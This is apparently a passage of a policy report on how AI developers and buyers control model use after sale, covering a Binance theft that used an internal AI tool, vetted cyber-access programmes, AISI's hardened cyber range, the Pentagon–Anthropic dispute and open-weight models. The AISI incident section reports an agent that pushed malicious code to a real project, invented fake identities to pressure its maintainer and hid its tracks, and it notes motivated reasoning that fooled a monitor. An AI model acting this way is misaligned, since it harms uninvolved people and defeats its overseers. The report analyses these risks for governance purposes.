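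In the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers went a step further and took over a tool inside the company. They stole $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026 after months of preparation, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance says the attack involved a sham job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency.

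This was diversion, even though nothing left the company. A company gives an internal tool access to its systems so that employees can do their work, and whoever controls the tool can use the same access. Binance had presumably decided which of its people could use the tool, but that decision did not restrict someone who had taken it over.

Accounts of the theft stress different causes. In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling an AI what to produce. The expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* pointed to both fake interviews and weak security around AI at work. That broader explanation fits the known sequence of events better, since the attackers also relied on a tampered download. Without the tool, they might have reached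 the engineers another way, perhaps more slowly.

An outside provider would have had little chance of stopping the theft. If the tool used a hosted model, the requests would have come from Binance's account and concerned Binance's own systems, as the provider would expect. Only Binance could compare the tool's actions with its engineers' instructions. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). By 31 October it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, though this doesn't mean it recovered the stolen money.

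### Identifiers and logs for agents

Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments support two technical tools for tracking AI agents. One is an identifier, a label that an agent would show the people and companies it deals with so they know that it is an agent and which developer is accountable. The other is an activity log, a record of what the agent did.

The two are most useful together. Suppose an agent orders a bank transfer at 14:02, and the bank stores the agent's identifier with the transaction. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank can give the identifier to the model's provider, which can look up the session, and to the application's maker, which can look up the user. Without the identifier, both companies would have to search their records for activity around that time. Even a simple label on the false tip would have let the Philadelphia police see at once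 that an AI system had sent it and whom to call.

A plain label is easy to leave off or copy. Criminals won't volunteer one, so a website that relies on identifiers has to refuse or restrict agents without them, which requires telling agents from people. A cryptographic signature can stop one company's agent from posing as another's, but it doesn't help if someone has taken over the real agent. The stolen API key would have carried the victim's identifier, and Binance's tool would have carried Binance's, though investigators would at least have known which company to contact.

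Logs raise the question of who should hold them, because a complete record of an office agent's week would include private letters, passwords and business plans, and the provider or others could misuse or lose it. Stein and colleagues point to techniques for analysing such data without exposing individuals, and to studies in which researchers give agents test tasks instead of watching real users. Test tasks fully protect users' privacy but don't show what a particular customer is doing. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent reviewers need access and funding.

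The spyware Graphite has an audit log that the customer keeps but cannot erase. A similar log would suit a hospital with zero data retention, because the provider would still hold no patient data. It would also have been useful at Binance, where the customer wanted to know what had happened. In the espionage case, the customer, GTG-1002, was the attacker, so Anthropic could not have relied on it to hand over the log.

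## Cyber abilities unlocked for approved customers

Security professionals use some of the same techniques as criminals. To find out how serious a flaw is, a tester may write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and run it against a client's network. Many defenders find that the leading AI models often refuse to help with such work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by approving certain customers and loosening the safeguards for them. This is the clearest AI example of a capability that the seller switches on after sale.

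### What approval unlocks

A hosted model's safeguards include both refusals trained into the model and external filters that screen requests. Removing only the filters can change very little, as figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show. OpenAI wrote requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and measured how often its models complied.

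| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. For Blue, OpenAI removed the outer layer from GPT-5.6 Sol, which helps with defensive jobs such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. For Red, it trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and do better at certain specialised tasks.

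That training seems to have affected the model's refusals more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. In the standard version of a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best. So the ordinary model probably already had most of the abilities that Red customers gained.

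OpenAI is stricter with its newer models. Under the rules it had published by the end of November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red.

Anthropic used to offer approved customers a single level of access. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three:

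| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

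All three tiers cover recent versions of Mythos and prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay on.

### What the companies check

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use the model. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

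Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company with its own testing team must document its security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no target time for those reviews.

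OpenAI asks for similar information about the applicant and the intended work. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Both companies also try to control who uses the approved account. Anthropic requires organisations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. For the higher tiers, organisations must also attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. These attestations are the customer's own statements, like much of the reporting that Golden Sentry accepts from governments at war.

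A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for clients needs a second approval. Under the permitted arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never sends requests to the model or sees its raw output. This keeps control of the model with people Anthropic has approved.

### Records and withdrawal

Vetted access would be much weaker if nobody could review how customers used it, so Anthropic requires approved customers to let it retain data unless they have an exemption that allows zero data retention for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Anthropic's models, staff cannot yet review the activity that automated systems flag. For now, Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption, so it may be least able to examine the work of approved customers on Bedrock.

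Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. As with the audit log of the spyware Graphite, the customer would have to be prevented from erasing the data. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could destroy the evidence.

OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak. Customers with zero data retention must also set up an arrangement called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls on Daybreak, and said in August that it was working on improvements.

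Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving outside customers without approval is grounds for removal. Enforcing the limit on user numbers doesn't require anyone to judge the customer's behaviour. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

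An addendum to OpenAI's contract also requires an approved customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over prohibited use of the approved credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives a company a good financial reason to guard its accounts, though it would do little to deter a criminal using a stolen one.

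### A simulated network that fell in every completed run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

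Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no passwords for the company's systems. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password in the research division, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only this objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools.

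*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds very often under these conditions, but they don't prove that it never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

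Several conditions favoured the attacker. Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Real companies may have staff who would notice an intruder within 15 hours, but unlike Zero Energy, they also tend to have old equipment and careless users.

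The low cost matters even if most real attacks would fail. Suppose defenders stop 19 attempts out of 20, and a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one. An attacker would then pay about $3,400 in model use for each break-in.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High" on the company's scale. OpenAI says Daybreak leaves some safeguards in place, so approved customers don't get quite the same access AISI had. But Red reduces refusals on both models, so approving a customer for Red is an important decision.

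### A trusted customer loses control of an agent

AISI is a known public body, about as trustworthy a customer as an AI company could have, and it had a legitimate reason to use models without their cyber safeguards. But in July 2026, an agent it was testing attacked people who weren't involved in the test.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. AISI had asked it to solve a challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the cyber classifiers off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to solve the challenge through a real open-source project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

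On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

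AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

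AISI partly blamed its own setup. Some prompts were misconfigured, which made the challenge seem impossible to the agent within the permitted scope. Testers also hadn't told the agent to leave real people alone, because they hadn't previously thought this necessary. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and it and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When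 they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

When asked directly, the model often said such an attack would harm a real person. But during the task, it frequently found bad reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its plan is acceptable so that it can carry on. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

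Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this incident and three others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

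Newer models attacked less, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or models detecting that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This matters for approved customers because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could still misbehave in their ordinary work.

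No check of AISI's identity or purpose would have prevented this, because both were legitimate. A provider reading the agent's reasoning might also have missed it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions seem justified. Network traffic triggered AISI's alarm, so the agent's explanations did not affect it. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and developed monitoring for its tests.

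Other approved customers may be less well prepared. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work away from the open internet and to specify which systems the agent may access. It also offers an automatic review that can block risky actions. In August it was "strongly encouraging" customers to use this review rather than requiring them to.

### The argument for vetted access

The main benefit is that defenders can find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The researchers also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. The security firm SpecterOps, a customer quoted by OpenAI, said the model had finished work in under a day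 that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the quotation, but SpecterOps knows the subject well, having also helped AISI build Zero Energy.

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this gave them time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws, because a list of unfixed flaws would also help anyone who stole it.

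Refusing defenders access also does little to stop attackers who have other tools. In September a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and said that attackers were using cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

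Approval also gives the provider a verified name to link to suspicious activity, which it often lacks for an ordinary account. Once professionals have another way to get help, the provider can be stricter with everyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies even tighter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

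### The argument against

A passport, a company registration and a testing certificate are good evidence of who a customer is, but much weaker evidence of what the customer will do. Suppose an approved firm has a contract to test a bank, and one of its employees uses the same commands against the bank's competitor. The account and the type of work look normal, so the provider can't notice the difference unless it knows which systems the firm may test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that each test has permission, but its published application requirements don't include providing a list of the systems to be tested in advance. Such a list would help, although clients might not want to share it and the firm would have to keep it up to date.

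OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks and questions about professional use will not prevent all misuse. The company combines them with other safeguards, some of which it relaxes for approved customers.

Thieves also have more reason to target an account that can do more. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that people without approval got into the model through a chain of breaches of other companies' tools while Anthropic was restricting access. The rule about replacing keys every seven days should limit the damage from some thefts, such as the three-week misuse of a stolen key that Anthropic reported. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make it harder to get in with a stolen password.

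Limits on the number of users help for a similar reason. If each user has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, independently of the others, the chance that it happens to at least one is:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of users. For the 25 people allowed under Specialized Access, that is about 22%, and for the 75 allowed under Red Team Access it is about 53%. The 1% is only an assumption, and stricter security should lower it, but a large team is clearly harder to protect than a small one.

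These precautions exclude some honest defenders. Anthropic offers smaller testing firms a route to Red Team Access without a major accreditation, but the business must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, so a new firm or a single expert can't qualify. Independent researchers can get Defense Access from Anthropic, including for Mythos, but OpenAI normally gives them only Blue, which doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. A small hospital with one IT employee may never apply to either company, and would then have to depend on a security supplier that does.

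### Missing figures on misuse

The programmes are large enough for misuse to be a practical concern. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding Daybreak's predecessor to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. If 3,000 people had access and 1% misused it, OpenAI would need to find 30 misusers.

Neither company's programme documents state how many applicants it has rejected, how many approvals it has withdrawn or how often approved customers have misused their access. The published percentages measure how often models refuse test requests. The single Fable and Mythos case in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report is not a count of misuse by approved cyber customers. By contrast, the State Department publishes an annual count of unfavourable Blue Lantern checks, and even the spyware company NSO has disclosed how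 many customers it cut off.

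## AI models sold to armed forces

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor many of the customers they approve for cyber work, but a military customer can stop its supplier from monitoring it. The US Department of Defense runs AI models on classified networks that the developer can't monitor. In 2026 the department and Anthropic had a dispute over whether the company could still limit how the military used its models.

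### How Claude got onto classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public information about the arrangement comes from the lawsuits that followed, especially Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

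Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the model Anthropic sells to the public. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company trained it to handle classified material that ordinary Claude might refuse. The usage policy for Pentagon work also allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

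The Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. A model gets there like this:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that has its own contract with the Pentagon.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and how it behaves, using prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
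3. The Pentagon approves the model, which then runs in a fixed form. Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down.
4. Military users send it prompts, which Anthropic can't read. Software gives the prompts risk scores, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.
5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

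This account comes from Anthropic's own staff, and it suited the company to say that it could not interfere. But the government runs the networks, so it was well placed to contradict the account, and Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence against it.

So Anthropic could neither check nor enforce the two prohibitions. Microsoft was able to disable services used by an Israeli military unit after a newspaper reported misuse. If a newspaper had reported that the Pentagon was using Claude Gov to spy on Americans, Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version, but the existing model would have kept running.

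An outside inspector with the right clearance could look for high risk scores and then read the prompts behind them, provided that the Pentagon or its contractor had kept both. It isn't clear from the court papers who reads the scores, or whether anyone does.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

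Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. He objected to surveillance because, he said, the law did not yet account for what AI can do. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans' movements, purchases and contacts. Its staff could not read them all, which protects people in practice, but an AI model could assemble them into a profile of each person without anyone breaking a law.

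On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

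Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March.

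Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

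The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly build a weakness into a future version. This worry is more reasonable, because a developer shapes each new model and testers can miss things. The buyer was worried about what the seller might lock, unlike in the earlier cases, where sellers and exporting states worried about what a buyer might unlock after the sale.

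### Claude and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports to the court that said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. In his memo, Michael used the episode against Anthropic, writing that its leaders had questioned, during active military operations, a use that their terms clearly permitted.

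Accounts of what was said differ. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use was wrong, or had some other concern.

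The episode suggests that a developer may struggle to learn how the military has used its model. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts or the risk scores, so in practice it could only ask the contractor or the Pentagon, or rely on news reports. The Pentagon then cited a question from Anthropic as a reason to distrust the company, so another supplier might reasonably conclude that it's safer not to ask.

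The court papers don't show what Claude did in the operation. It may have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid. Neither use would obviously break Anthropic's two rules, since the target was not American and nothing in the court papers suggests that Claude controlled weapons. An answer from Palantir might therefore have shown that the Pentagon had kept its promise. Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation the restrictions had obstructed. That may well be true, but he was no better placed to know whether the military had ignored them.

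### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because it had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the risk of financial harm to one company did not justify judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. The same court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

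The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law at issue in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin ruled that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. The law at issue in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this law does not require bad intentions because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

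The two courts differed more in their verdicts than in their views of the technology. Lin found that Anthropic has no control over a model once it is running. The majority in Washington relied on the control Anthropic has beforehand, through training, and said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct. A developer can't interfere with a model that stays fixed, but that model is soon out of date, and a military that wants the newest one has to keep trusting whoever trains it.

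They did disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to the language of the announcements, Michael's email, and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its newer Mythos model. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions.

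Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's ruling did not lift the Washington designation. A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because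 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department was collapsing. OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the contract had written limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, that OpenAI would keep control of its safeguards, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved.

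| Term | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful uses, with limits in both areas | Someone with access to military records |
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Cloud only | The cloud company |
| Safeguards | Set in training, plus risk scores hidden from Anthropic | Controlled by OpenAI | The supplier before delivery, and afterwards only with access |
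| Cleared staff | Clearances, but no view of prompts | Cleared staff involved | The staff, as far as the Pentagon lets them see |

Cloud-only operation is the easiest of these terms to verify, because a cloud company knows whether a model is running in its data centres and whether anyone has copied it elsewhere. But it is only a partial check on autonomous weapons. It rules out putting the model inside a drone that has to work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

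Safeguards that the supplier controls could do more, because they can work without anyone reading secret prompts. A model might refuse to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, for example, but it would have to recognise the task, and someone could divide the work into requests that each look like ordinary data processing. Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, so the military has good reason to want control over safeguards, or at least to test them thoroughly.

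Cleared staff can monitor how a buyer uses a model only if they also have a right to see that use. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and cleared personnel, but it couldn't read the prompts. OpenAI's staff may have better access, but secrecy laws would limit whom they could tell about a suspected breach. They would probably have to report it to the Pentagon or an inspector general, and could not simply tell the public why OpenAI had withdrawn a service.

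In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so he wasn't neutral. Whether he was right depends largely on what OpenAI's staff can see and whether OpenAI can act on it.

The written limits are also unclear about how many people an agency has to watch before the surveillance is "mass", and whether a weapon is autonomous if an officer approves a list of 200 targets in a minute. The State Department once cleared a foreign partner of misusing an American aircraft because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits, and the same could happen with AI models. A contract that allows all lawful uses avoids some of these questions, but its limits then depend on the law, which government lawyers usually interpret first. People under secret surveillance seldom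 find out in time to challenge that interpretation in court.

### Who should set the limits, and who should check them

The government's best argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but Amodei was not elected. A company also lacks the intelligence that officers have when they decide, and its limits can work badly in an emergency. An officer whose ship is under attack by dozens of drones can't wait for a software company's permission, but according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

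Anthropic denies that it ever wanted to approve operations, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy. But even an offer to grant exceptions would give a company some say over operations. If a limit might endanger troops, the company and the military should write an exception into the contract in advance.

The main argument for letting a supplier refuse is that it knows its own model. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, so its judgment that the model isn't ready for autonomous weapons deserves attention, even from people who think the military should have the final say. A lawful order can still require more of a machine than it can reliably do. A refusal also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's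 needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic has never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

Anthropic has the better case on this point. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a company that accepted its terms. The designation went much further, and it could make other suppliers afraid to propose any limits. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if all took effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

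A supplier's right to refuse terms doesn't let it monitor whether the buyer follows them. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon would have been checking itself. Courts, legislatures and inspectors general are better placed than either, because they can demand records without the supplier's permission and without taking part in the operation. Italy's parliamentary committee searched the intelligence services' spyware logs in this way. An American inspector general could do the same with Claude's prompts and risk scores without revealing them to Anthropic.

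These institutions have weaknesses too. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and the president can remove them. The two courts examined why the government had penalised a supplier, not what the military had done with the model. Congress was supposed to receive an explanation of the milder measures Hegseth had considered before the California designation, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to its committees.

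## Models that anyone can download

The Pentagon kept Anthropic from seeing how it used Claude, but Anthropic knew who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next version. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has it. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amazon can monitor Bedrock customers much as other providers monitor hosted accounts. It has no record of how people use downloaded copies and can't take them back. It learns that someone has fine-tuned a copy only if users publish the result or somebody notices it.

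Trained safeguards are a weak substitute for monitoring. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of an open model can remove its external filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining costs far less than building a model. The safeguards still stop people who don't bother to remove them, but those people are probably not the main worry.

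### How much further training adds

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. About three months later, in October, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

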